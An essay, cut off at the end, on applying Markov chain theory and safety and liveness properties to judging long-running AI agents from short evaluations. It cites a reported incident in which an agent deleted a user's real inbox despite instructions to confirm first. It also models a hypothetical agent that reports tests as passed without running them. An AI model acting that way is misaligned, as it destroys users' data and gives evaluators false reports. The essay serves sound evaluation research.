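# What short evaluations can and cannot show about long-running AI agents

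## Agent runs, Markov chains and mixing time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. Developers evaluate agents before releasing them, and many of these evaluations are short. The agent gets a task and takes tens or hundreds of actions, and a grader scores the outcome. Deployed agents can work for much longer. The essay *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep making progress for days or weeks, across many context windows (the stretches of text that a model can take in at once). AgentWiki, a reference site, cites a report that the model Kimi K2.6 worked for more than twelve hours and made more than 4,000 tool calls. At roughly that pace, 100,000 actions would take twelve or thirteen days.

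An evaluator may have to judge how an agent will behave over 100,000 actions after watching it for only 200 at a time. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had trialled an agent on a test inbox for weeks, and the workflow had worked. On her real inbox, the agent deleted everything, despite instructions to pause and ask for confirmation first. Weeks of good behaviour had guaranteed very little, but the real inbox was also a different environment, so the failure cannot be attributed to run length alone.

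Statisticians faced a similar problem decades ago with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that draws samples by running a random process until it settles. They too have to judge from a finite run whether the process has settled, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents. One large difference is that a user of MCMC knows the distribution the process should settle into, up to a constant factor, and designs the process so that it will, while an evaluator of an agent has neither advantage.

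### Steps, states and chains

A *step* is one action of the agent together with the environment's response. A *run* is one unbroken sequence of steps from a given start. The *test horizon* is the number of steps in an evaluation run, and the *deployment horizon* is the number the deployed agent will take. In the case above, the test horizon is 200 and the deployment horizon is 100,000.

The *state* is everything that influences the next step: the text in the context window, stored memory, files, and the condition of the environment. It usually holds more than an observer would think to check. If an agent writes a wrong note into its memory file at step 40 and reads it back at step 4,000, the note is part of the state throughout, even though someone inspecting the agent's actions at step 3,000 would see nothing wrong.

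A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, illustrate this with a walker on the corners of a hexagon who tosses a coin to decide which way to go. Where the walker stood two thousand steps ago makes no difference to the next move. In symbols, with Xₜ for the state after t steps:

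Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = y | Xₜ = x, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = y | Xₜ = x) = P(x, y)

The numbers P(x, y) form the transition matrix P. Its entries are nonnegative, and each row sums to one because the process must be in some state at the next step. Multiplying t copies of P gives Pᵗ, whose entry Pᵗ(x, y) is the chance of being in y exactly t steps after being in x.

For an agent, the Markov property holds almost by definition if the state includes everything that matters, because anything in the past that still makes a difference must have left a trace in the state. (The entries of P must also stay fixed, which fails if the developer swaps the model halfway through.) But such a state is so large that it may never recur, and nobody observes all of it. Evaluators work with a coarse summary, such as "on task" or "off task", and a summary of a Markov chain need not be a Markov chain.

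### Settling down, and how long it takes

Imagine a thousand copies of the same agent, and a count after every step of how many copies are in each state. At first the shares change. A *stationary distribution*, written π, is a distribution over states that, once reached, stays the same from step to step, even though the individual copies keep moving:

π(y) = Σₓ π(x) P(x, y), or in matrix form πP = π

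Not every chain converges to the same distribution from every start. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) gives two small counterexamples. In the first, a walker on a polygon with an even number of corners must move one corner left or right at each step. If the walker starts on an even-numbered corner, it will always be on even-numbered corners at even times and odd-numbered corners at odd times, so the chain is *periodic*. In the second, a walker on one of two separate polygons can never reach the other, so the chain is *reducible*. It has no single stationary distribution, because any split of the probability between the two polygons persists. Agents can also take actions that they cannot undo. After deleting the only copy of a file, for example, an agent may be unable to return to any state in which that file exists. A chain with finitely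 many states that is neither periodic nor reducible converges to π from every start.

Convergence needs a measure of distance. The *total variation distance* between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

‖μ − ν‖ = max over events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)| = ½ Σₓ |μ(x) − ν(x)|

This measure is demanding and useful for safety. If the distribution of the agent's state at some step is within 0.01 of π, the probability that the agent is in a harmful state at that step differs from its long-run value by at most one percentage point, however "harmful" is defined.

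The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which the chain is within 1/4 of its stationary distribution in total variation, whatever its start:

d(t) = max over starts x of ‖Pᵗ(x, ·) − π‖, and t_mix = the smallest t with d(t) ≤ 1/4

The 1/4 is a convention, and the exact value makes little difference because the distance is at most 1/2ᵏ after k mixing times. Ten mixing times therefore bring it below 0.001. The condition "whatever its start" matters more. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, distinguish the mixing time from the time a chain needs from one given start. The time from a given start is never longer than the mixing time and can be shorter. An evaluator who begins every run with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the files learns, at best, about runs from that one start.

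How quickly the chain settles depends on the eigenvalues of P, the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector f satisfies Pf = λf. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution. The others correspond to departures from that distribution, which shrink by a factor of |λ| at each step, so the departure whose eigenvalue has the second-largest absolute value shrinks most slowly. The *spectral gap* is one minus that absolute value, and its reciprocal is the *relaxation time*, so a chain with a small gap mixes slowly.

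How tightly the gap fixes the mixing time depends on whether the chain is *reversible*, meaning that in the long run moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. For reversible chains, with t_rel for the relaxation time and π_min for the stationary probability of the rarest state,

(t_rel − 1) · ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ t_rel · ln(4/π_min)

The spectral gap can be a misleading guide to mixing time when a chain is not reversible. *General mixing time bounds for finite Markov chains* (2013) gives an example of a non-reversible chain on N states whose mixing time is of the order of N times its relaxation time. Agent runs are probably not reversible, because agents do things in a particular order, such as writing code and then testing it, and a log of those steps would make no sense backwards. Even an accurate spectral gap for an agent could therefore lead us to underestimate its mixing time.

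### What users of MCMC do

According to Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC*, "Monte Carlo" began as a joke about the casino and soon became the ordinary term for simulating random processes. The Markov chain version followed shortly after at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its best-known use today is in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst wants the *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value of a model's unknown parameters is, given prior belief and the data. The analyst can easily calculate how much more plausible one value is than another, but turning these relative weights into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every possible value, which is often infeasible to compute.

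The original method, the Metropolis algorithm, avoids this problem. From the current state x, the program proposes a random move to some state y, using a rule that makes the reverse proposal equally likely. It then computes the ratio π(y)/π(x), in which the unknown constant cancels. If the ratio is 1 or more, the program makes the move. If the ratio is less than 1, the program moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at x. The resulting chain has the posterior as a stationary distribution, and the analyst can estimate any average over the posterior by averaging over the states the chain visits.

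The construction guarantees where the chain is heading. It does not fix the date of arrival, and the analyst has to stop at some point. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, split the expected squared error of the resulting estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = (bias)² + variance

The estimate is biased because the chain started somewhere other than the target distribution, and it has variance because the run is finite. The recommended workflow for addressing both is to start three or more chains in different places, discard the first part of each as a warm-up, average over the rest, and check that the chains agree, for instance with R-hat, a statistic that compares variation between chains with variation within them.

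How long a run needs to be depends on its purpose, and a run long enough to give the right answer can be much too short to show that the answer is right. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model to an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school to estimate the recovery time, and repeated the computation five times. With 4,000 draws after the warm-up, the median was 1.85 days every time. With only 40 draws, it ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days, which is just as good for any medical decision. But they knew that 40 draws were enough only because they had also taken 4,000.

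Margossian and Gelman also describe the worry that there may be a hidden *mode*, a region where the process would stay for a long time, that none of the chains has found. One could keep running the chains for ever in case it exists. They set aside these "dragons in unexplored regions of probability space" and give practical advice, which is reasonable in much of applied statistics. But people who evaluate agents are often hired to look for such hidden modes.

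Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that in most practical applications, nobody has a useful bound on the mixing time. A user may not know whether a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states mixes in 1,000 steps or in 2⁵⁰. Users rely instead on diagnostics that cannot guarantee convergence, and testing for convergence is computationally hard in general.

### How far the comparison holds

Agent runs and Markov chain samplers are hard to judge from a short run for the same reasons. Successive steps depend on one another, so 2,000 steps carry less information than 2,000 independent observations. The start of a run is typically unrepresentative. The process may also have regions that it rarely enters or leaves.

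Several papers apply Markov chain concepts directly to language models. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) studies agents as chains over states, including two that use GPT-5 nano. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) models conversations as chains and uses the second eigenvalue to measure how long the opening keeps its influence. It took ten rounds for most combinations of model and dataset to come within 0.01 of the stationary distribution, and the decay was slowest on a dataset about refusals. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) followed chains of sentences from GPT-4o-mini for 500 iterations, treating each sentence as a state. The chains had not settled by the end, and more than two-thirds were still producing sentences that had not appeared before. A transition matrix fitted to the recurring sentences had a narrow spectral gap. The ten rounds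 and 500 iterations are not comparable, since the systems and the definitions of a state differ, but they suggest that a language model has no single mixing time.

The comparison fails because an MCMC user has two advantages that the evaluator lacks. First, the user knows the target distribution up to a constant, so they can calculate the relative weight of any two states and notice when a chain is sitting somewhere implausible. The evaluator has no such formula, and the long-run share of time that the agent spends behaving badly is what they are trying to find out. Second, the user controls the design. They can replace a slow-mixing algorithm with a better one without changing the target, but an evaluator who modifies an agent to make it mix faster ends up with a different agent whose long-run behavior is also different.

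### A two-mode agent

Two states are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that an agent starts every run in a good mode, in which it does its job, but can switch to a bad mode, in which it reports tests as passed without running them. At each step, it switches from good to bad with probability p = 1/10,000 and from bad to good with probability q = 1/100,000. Suppose also, generously, that the evaluator can recognise the mode from any single step.

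| | to good | to bad |
|---|---|---|
| from good | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| from bad | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

In the stationary distribution, the flow from good to bad must equal the flow back, so π(good) · p = π(bad) · q. The two shares sum to one, which gives

π(bad) = p/(p + q) = 0.0001/0.00011 = 10/11 ≈ 91%

This matches the average lengths of stay. A visit to the good mode lasts 10,000 steps on average and a visit to the bad mode lasts 100,000, so the agent spends an average of ten out of every eleven steps in the bad mode.

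Now let b(t) be the probability that the agent is in the bad mode after t steps. It gets there either by already being bad and staying so, or by being good and switching:

b(t + 1) = (1 − q) · b(t) + p · (1 − b(t)) = p + (1 − p − q) · b(t)

Subtracting π(bad) from both sides leaves

b(t + 1) − π(bad) = (1 − p − q) · (b(t) − π(bad))

The difference from stationarity therefore shrinks at each step by the factor 1 − p − q = 0.99989, which is the second eigenvalue. The spectral gap is 0.00011 and the relaxation time about 9,091 steps. Since a run starts with b(0) = 0,

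b(t) = (10/11) · (1 − 0.99989ᵗ)

With only two states, the total variation distance is just the gap between b(t) and π(bad), or (10/11) · 0.99989ᵗ. This falls to 1/4 when 0.99989ᵗ = 0.275, so t = ln 0.275 / ln 0.99989, or about 11,700 steps. A run that started in the bad mode would be only 1/11 away from stationarity at step zero, so the good start is the worst case and 11,700 is the mixing time. (A two-state chain is always reversible, and the bounds given earlier put the mixing time between about 6,300 and 34,400.)

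| Steps from a good start | Chance of being in the bad mode at that step | Chance of never having entered it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.005% |

An evaluator who makes ten test runs of 200 steps gives the agent 2,000 chances to switch to the bad mode. The probability that it never switches is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. In that case, comparing the runs won't reveal the problem, because all ten show only good behavior. Yet over a deployment of 100,000 steps, the same agent will spend, on average, about 83% of its steps in the bad mode, and the chance that it never enters that mode is about one in 22,000.

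More testing helps the evaluator estimate p. With 150 runs of 200 steps, the evaluator has a 95% chance of catching at least one switch. But the long-run share of bad steps depends just as much on q, and clean runs provide no information about q. An agent with the same p that recovered with probability 1/100 per step would be bad only about 1% of the time in the long run, yet it would have the same 82% chance of passing the ten-run test.

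Catching a switch early in a run would help to tell these two agents apart, because the one that recovers quickly would usually be back in the good mode before the 200 steps were up. Smaller differences in q would still be hard to detect. If q were 1/10,000 instead of 1/100,000, the long-run share of bad behaviour would be 50% instead of 91%. But with 200 steps left, the chance of recovering would be 2% at the higher q and 0.2% at the lower, so an evaluator would need to catch a great many switches to see the difference.

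## Deciding what the evaluation is meant to show

"The agent behaves well over long runs" is too vague to test. It may mean that bad behaviour is rare on average, that the agent will probably get through its deployment without failing, that it never fails at all, or that it always recovers. These claims are so different that one is true of the two-mode agent while the other three are badly false.

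PRISM, a program that checks claims against a probabilistic model of a system, needs a different formula for each claim. In PRISM's *Property Specification*, S stands for a long-run share of time, P for a probability, G for "always", F for "eventually" and ! for "not".

| Claim | Formula | The two-mode agent, from a good start |
|---|---|---|
| Average: bad behaviour takes up under 1% of steps in the long run | `S<0.01 [ "bad" ]` | False: 91% in the long run, and about 83% over the first 100,000 steps |
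| Deadline: no failure within 100,000 steps, with probability at least 95% | `P>=0.95 [ G<=100000 !"bad" ]` | False: the probability is 0.005% |
| Never: the agent does not fail, however long it runs | `P>=1 [ G !"bad" ]` | False: it fails within 100,000 steps almost certainly |
| Recovery: the agent always returns to normal | `P>=1 [ G F !"bad" ]` | True, but a visit to the bad mode lasts 100,000 steps on average |

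### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort such claims by whether watching a program could ever show them to be false. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that have it. A *safety property* rules out some bad event. If an execution σ lacks the property P, then the bad event has happened by some identifiable step i, and no continuation β can undo that:

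if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β (where σᵢ is the first i states of σ)

A *liveness property* requires some good event, and every finite beginning α leaves that event possible:

for every α there is some β with αβ ∈ P

The never claim is a safety property. One failure at step 70,000 refutes it, even if the agent repairs the damage on the next step. The recovery claim is a liveness property, and no finite run can refute or confirm it. An agent that has behaved badly for ten million steps might return to normal on the next one, and it might later relapse and stay bad.

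These limits apply to someone who only watches the agent's behavior. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that a person who knows which algorithm is running may be able to infer that it will never reach some state. Similarly, an engineer who knows the system and sees that an agent has deleted its own login credentials can reasonably conclude that it won't recover by itself. A longer log would add little support for that conclusion.

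Many requirements combine the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take the requirement "The agent finishes the migration and never alters a customer record." One altered record is enough to show that the agent violated the safety part, but an unfinished run doesn't show whether the agent would eventually have met the liveness part by finishing the migration.

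*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction between safety and liveness to properties with numerical values. It uses a hypothetical "ghost monitor" that tracks which values are still possible during a run. The monitor can reject the claim that a system's longest response time is at most five seconds as soon as one response takes six. It can never reject a claim about the long-run average response time, because any finite beginning has no weight in an infinite average. The same is true of an agent's long-run share of bad steps, which could still turn out to be 100% after a million good steps.

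The deadline claim is easier to test in one respect, since a run of 100,000 steps always settles whether that run contained a failure. But the 95% refers to all the runs the agent might have. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to properties of a whole set of executions. One of its examples is a limit on mean response time over all executions, which a system can meet even if a few executions are very slow. Likewise, one failed run doesn't refute the deadline claim, which allows one failure in twenty. Two failures in two independent runs come close to refuting it, because they would happen at most once in 400 times if the claim were true. Supporting the claim takes more runs. An evaluator needs 59 clean runs, or 5.9 million steps, to say that a failure probability above 5% would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

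### Averages and mixing

Few evaluators care about an average over infinitely many steps. They can make the claim testable by giving it a horizon, for example "fewer than 1,000 of the first 100,000 steps are bad", which the thousandth bad step would refute. Whether an agent meets a limit can depend heavily on the horizon chosen. Over 200 steps from a good start, the two-mode agent meets a 1% limit, spending just under 1% of its steps in the bad mode on average. Over 100,000 steps, the figure is about 83%. An evaluator with thousands of short tests could measure the 1% very precisely and still underestimate the rate in deployment by a factor of about eighty.

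The discrepancy arises because the test is much shorter than the mixing time of about 11,700 steps. Mixing time also affects how precisely a single long run estimates an average. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) proves error bounds whose constants are proportional to the mixing time. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) uses a bound that assumes the chain has already reached its stationary distribution, so it discards at least the first 30/γ steps, where γ is the spectral gap. For the two-mode agent, whose spectral gap is 0.00011, that means discarding about 273,000 steps, but the whole deployment is only 100,000 steps long. Unlike MCMC users, evaluators also can't ignore an agent's early steps, because those steps are part of what the customer gets.

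An average also hides how the bad behaviour is spread across runs. About 98% of the two-mode agent's 200-step runs contain no bad steps, and in the other 2%, about half the steps are bad on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which an agent earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If *expected* damage must not exceed five, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. A sixth of runs do no damage, and about one in fifteen does fifteen units or more. If the limit of five applies to every run, the best policy does exactly five units of damage in every run.

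### Deadlines and first failures

Let τ be the step at which the agent first fails. The deadline claim concerns only τ:

Pr(τ > 100,000) ≥ 0.95

If entering the bad mode counts as failure, the two-mode agent completes T steps without failing with probability Pr(τ > T) = (1 − p)ᵀ = 0.9999ᵀ, which does not depend on the recovery probability q. The agent meets the 95% standard only for deadlines of up to 512 steps. Meeting it at 100,000 steps would require p to be about one in 1.95 million, or 195 times smaller than it is.

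Changing p and q separately shows that neither the average claim nor the deadline claim implies the other. The variant with the same p that recovers with probability 1/100 per step narrowly meets the average claim but fails the deadline claim as badly as the original. An agent that fails with probability one in two million per step and never recovers has a 95.1% chance of a clean deployment, so it meets the deadline claim, but it fails the average claim because in the long run it is bad 100% of the time.

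Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train agents to earn reward subject to safety limits, have to choose between the same two claims. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of, say, a robot colliding with something during an episode. An inequality in Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connects them in one direction:

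Pr(at least one bad step in T) ≤ expected number of bad steps in T

A strict enough average therefore guarantees a deadline claim. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5% over 100,000 steps, the expected number of bad steps must be at most 0.05, or one per two million steps. An average of 1% would allow 1,000 bad steps over the same run. That may be tolerable if a bad step is a clumsy search query, but if a bad step deletes a company's only customer database, the evaluator needs a deadline claim.

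Deadline claims also still make sense when there is no stationary distribution. An agent whose memory file only ever grows never returns to an earlier state, so it has no stationary distribution, and its long-run average may not exist. The probability that it reaches step 100,000 without a failure is still defined, and it depends only on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a first failure at each step if none has occurred before.

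Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) explain in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that observed runs alone can give statistical guarantees about what a Markov chain does within a fixed number of steps. Claims without a time limit, and claims about long-run averages, require extra knowledge, such as the chain's smallest transition probability. In their example, a chain seems to be stuck moving between two states. The chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1 if there is an unseen exit, however improbable, and 0.5 if there is none.

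The guarantee for deadline claims holds only if the runs are as long as the deadline. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, on testing by simulation, notes that ten steps are always enough to settle a ten-step claim. Ten thousand clean tests of 200 steps are good evidence about the first 200 steps, but they are evidence about later steps only if the evaluator makes an assumption about the hazard rate after step 200.

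### Claims without a time limit

A never claim is stronger than any deadline claim, and the two-mode agent is certain to violate it eventually, as is any agent with a constant failure probability above zero. A clean run can rule out large values of p. For example, 100,000 steps without a failure make p = 1/10,000 very hard to believe. But an agent with p = 1/1,000,000 would produce the same clean run 90% of the time, and the upper limit on p stays above zero however long the run is. A fact about the system would support a never claim better, for instance that the agent has no permission to delete the database.

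The recovery claim has the opposite defect, since a very bad agent can satisfy it. Every visit of the two-mode agent to the bad mode ends with probability 1, yet 37% of visits last longer than 100,000 steps, and in about 41% of deployments of that length the agent never returns to the good mode. Lamport defends liveness as a useful compromise against the objection that it is useless to know that a program will stop eventually if that could take a billion years. He adds that including a time limit turns the claim into a safety property. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound" anyway. An evaluator should write the bound down. Only 1% of the two-mode agent's visits to the bad mode end within 1,000 steps, and a bound that covered 95% of them would have to be about 300,000 steps.

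A run in which nothing goes wrong cannot show whether an agent recovers from faults. To test recovery, the evaluator has to start the agent in a bad state, perhaps by planting a false note in its memory. If the evaluator could put the two-mode agent in its bad mode and watch ten runs of 200 steps, there is a 98% chance that it would not recover in any of them. An agent that recovered with probability 1/100 per step would recover in about 87% of runs, so ten runs without a recovery would rule out a recovery rate that high. This test is limited because the agent may recover more easily from a planted fault than from one it developed on its own.

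### Units and starting points

The same agent can have a failure rate of 0.01%, 2% or 55%, depending on whether the rate is per step, per task or per day. The two-mode agent has a 0.01% chance of entering the bad mode at each step. If it starts in the good mode, its chance of entering the bad mode is 2% over a 200-step task and 55% over a first day of 8,000 steps, which is about the pace reported for Kimi K2.6. A limit of "under 1%" is therefore meaningless without a unit, and a daily limit becomes harder to meet whenever the developer makes the agent faster.

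Converting between units can also go wrong because bad behaviour changes how long tasks take. Suppose a task takes 200 steps when the agent runs the tests and 50 when it only pretends to. If it pretends on half its tasks, only 20% of its steps come from those tasks.

The starting state matters just as much. PRISM evaluates each formula from a particular state, and Wachi and colleagues' framework includes a distribution over initial states. The two-mode agent has a 98% chance of a clean 200-step run only if it starts in a good state. For a copy that has been running long enough to reach the stationary distribution, the chance is 9%. Unlike an agent in a fresh test, a deployed agent starts its second task in the state the first one left it in, unless the developer resets it.

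A complete deadline claim might therefore read: "An agent that starts with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the repository has at least a 95% probability of taking 100,000 steps without reporting that a test passed when it had not run that test." For the two-mode agent, the number of steps would have to be 512.

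## Testing whether an agent's logs behave like a Markov chain

The two-mode agent's limit of 512 steps follows from known switching probabilities, but an evaluator of a real agent has only logs. They could label each step, count how often each label follows another, and use the counts to estimate a transition matrix. They could then calculate mixing times and deadline probabilities from the matrix, but the results would be valid only if the labels behave like a Markov chain.

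### The full state is too large

For a language model working alone, the Markov property holds exactly at the finest level. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, take the text in the context window as the state. The model adds one token (a word or part of a word) at each step and drops the oldest token once the window is full. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, there are about Tᴷ states. Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has a unique stationary distribution and that, for n ≥ K,

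|Pⁿ(x, y) − π(y)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

The bound is useless for a real model. GPT-3's transition matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, and each row sums to one. This means ε cannot exceed one divided by the number of full windows, so the bound is almost uninformative until the model has produced more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens. Zekri and colleagues could compute the whole matrix only for a toy model with two tokens, a window of three and 14 states. They varied its temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The model settled in 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and in 30 steps at 2, but it had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. An evaluator who tests at one temperature therefore learns little about mixing at another.

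The uniqueness result does not carry over to agents, because some of their actions cannot be undone.

### What grouping does to a chain

Evaluators therefore have to group states under a few labels. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition under which the labels still form a Markov chain from every starting distribution: for any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. The paper illustrates this with a textbook model of the weather in the Land of Oz.

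| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" preserves the Markov property, because the chance of sun the next day is 1/4 after either. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" breaks it, because the chance of snow the next day is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain, so yesterday's label helps predict tomorrow's. If it snowed yesterday but not today, today is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and the chance of snow tomorrow is 3/8. If it snowed on neither day, the long-run probability that today is sunny is 1/4, and the chance of snow tomorrow is 5/16.

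Atay and colleagues expect groupings to preserve the Markov property only in exceptional cases. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that for some chains, no grouping works even with a longer fixed memory of past labels.

The error is small in the weather example, but it can be much larger for an agent. Suppose a variant of the two-mode agent goes bad in two stages. At each step it has a 1/10,000 chance of writing a false note into its memory. Once the note is there, the agent has a 1/1,000 chance per step of starting to fake test results. The evaluator doesn't inspect the memory and labels each step only "working" or "faking". From a very large number of 200-step tests, they would estimate the chance of moving from "working" to "faking" at about 1/108,000 per step.

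| Steps | Chance of having started to fake, according to the fitted chain | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 2,000 | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 99.995% |

The fitted chain matches the test results but predicts deployment badly, because most 200-step runs end before a note can cause any harm.

### Checking the labels

Researchers who simulate molecules have dealt with this problem for two decades. They group the arrangements of a molecule's atoms into states, count the transitions between them, and call the result a Markov state model. Their checks for Markov behavior work just as well on agent logs.

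The evaluator first chooses labels that should separate situations leading to different next steps. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert opinions on Markov models, Bowman prefers thousands or tens of thousands of small states for quantitative predictions, but warns that more states need more data. An agent's labels might combine the phase of the task, the last tool used and whether the memory contains a known error.

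The evaluator then counts transitions within each run. If nᵢⱼ is the number of times label j directly follows label i, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is nᵢⱼ divided by the total number of transitions out of i. The last step of one run and the first step of the next do not count as a transition.

Next, the evaluator splits the counts by the label before i. If the agent moves from "editing" to "testing" more often when it was reading documentation just before editing, the next label depends on more than the current one. This test cannot detect the two-stage agent, however many runs there are, because every label before the agent first starts to fake is "working", so there are no different histories to compare.

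Comparing early and late transitions can catch it, at a price. In 10,000 runs of 200 steps, about five agents would start to fake in the first 100 steps and about 14 in the second 100. That difference is suggestive, but it takes two million steps to obtain. (A difference may also mean that the agent is learning as it goes, in which case no fixed matrix describes it.)

The evaluator can also test the fitted chain against longer runs kept out of the fit. For a Markov chain, the transition matrix over n steps must equal the one-step matrix raised to the nth power. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, and *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) uses it to compare predictions from short intervals with direct estimates over longer ones. In fifty runs of 2,000 steps, about five agents would start to fake, while the fitted chain predicts one. These runs take 100,000 steps in total,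 a twentieth of the number needed for the early-and-late comparison.

A related check is to compute the second eigenvalue λ(τ) of the matrix for transitions over τ steps, and from it the *implied timescale* −τ / ln|λ(τ)|. In a Markov chain, this timescale is the same for every τ. But *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) notes that a constant timescale does not prove the Markov property, so the Chapman–Kolmogorov test is still necessary.

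### Fitting absorbing chains to agent traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that automates much of this procedure. It models each run as an *absorbing chain*, which moves among working states until it enters success or fatal failure, and then stays there. The program describes each step by features such as the tool type, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It clusters similar steps into states and counts the transitions between them. With Q for the matrix of moves between working states and r for the chances of succeeding on the next step, the probability of success within d steps is the starting state's entry in

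(I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵈ⁻¹) r

The program accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. One asks whether remembering an extra label improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the models that predict the next label from the last label and from the last two labels, respectively, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A positive value favours the simpler model. The other test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. On 15 sets of simulated traces in which the last two labels mattered, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone rejected none, while the AIC test rejected all 15. Matching the distribution of finishing times is therefore poor evidence that the next label depends only on the current one. The combined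 rule accepted all 30 sets that came from an ordinary Markov chain.

TraceToChain computes two 95% intervals for each transition probability, one from a Bayesian posterior and one from resampling whole traces. The median width is about 0.11 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Even the narrowest interval the paper reports has a width of 0.008, which is 80 times the two-mode agent's probability of going bad.

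For its main test, the paper generated 400 traces for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a Markov chain to half of them and predicted the other half. All seven chains passed, and the predicted success curves were within 5.3 percentage points of the observed ones at every horizon up to 50 steps. But all the traces were synthetic, generated from absorbing Markov chains with noise added, so the result shows that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove that the traces of working agents are Markov, and leaves tests on raw benchmark traces for future work. The held-out traces were also no longer than the fitted ones, so they did not test extrapolation to longer traces.

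Rare failures are a further difficulty. To avoid probabilities of zero, the program adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition. If an agent with a single working state takes 2,000 steps without finishing or failing, the program estimates its chance of failure as 1/2,003 per step, whether the true chance is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

### Words that can all reach one another

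*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* used real model output from a very simple task. The model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1 through Z = 26) and had to produce another such word, which became a new state. GPT-5 nano made 19,968 recorded transitions among 645 words. Of these words, 630 formed a single group in which every word could reach every other through observed transitions. The other 15 appeared as outputs but never as starting points, so it is unknown whether they lead back to the group.

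This is good evidence that the chain on those 630 words has a single stationary distribution, but it doesn't show how quickly the chain approaches it. The two-mode agent's states can also reach each other, yet its mixing time is about 11,700 steps. With only about 32 transitions per starting word, the test would almost always miss an exit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

The study's main question was whether the chains are reversible, a condition also known as detailed balance. If they are, each state x has a score V(x) such that

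ln(P(x, y) / P(y, x)) = V(x) − V(y)

For GPT-5 nano, the correlation between the two sides was 0.77. The same analysis gave 0.15 after the researchers randomised the destinations of the transitions, and 0.90 on simulated data that were reversible by construction. An agent that fitted formulas to data reached 0.92, while two control agents with random strings as states reached 0.37 and 0.43. The GPT-5 nano and formula-fitting chains are therefore roughly reversible, which would make the spectral gap a better guide to mixing time. But these agents only replaced one word or formula with another, and the paper warns that the result may not hold when states involve many tool calls, as they do in most long-running agents.

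Other models settled almost at once. The researchers ran 100 ten-step chains with each model from varied starting words, and 89 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 99 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reached the word "ATTITUDE". In the main experiment, 98% of Claude's attempts to leave that word failed to produce a valid new one.

### Conversations held in place by their history

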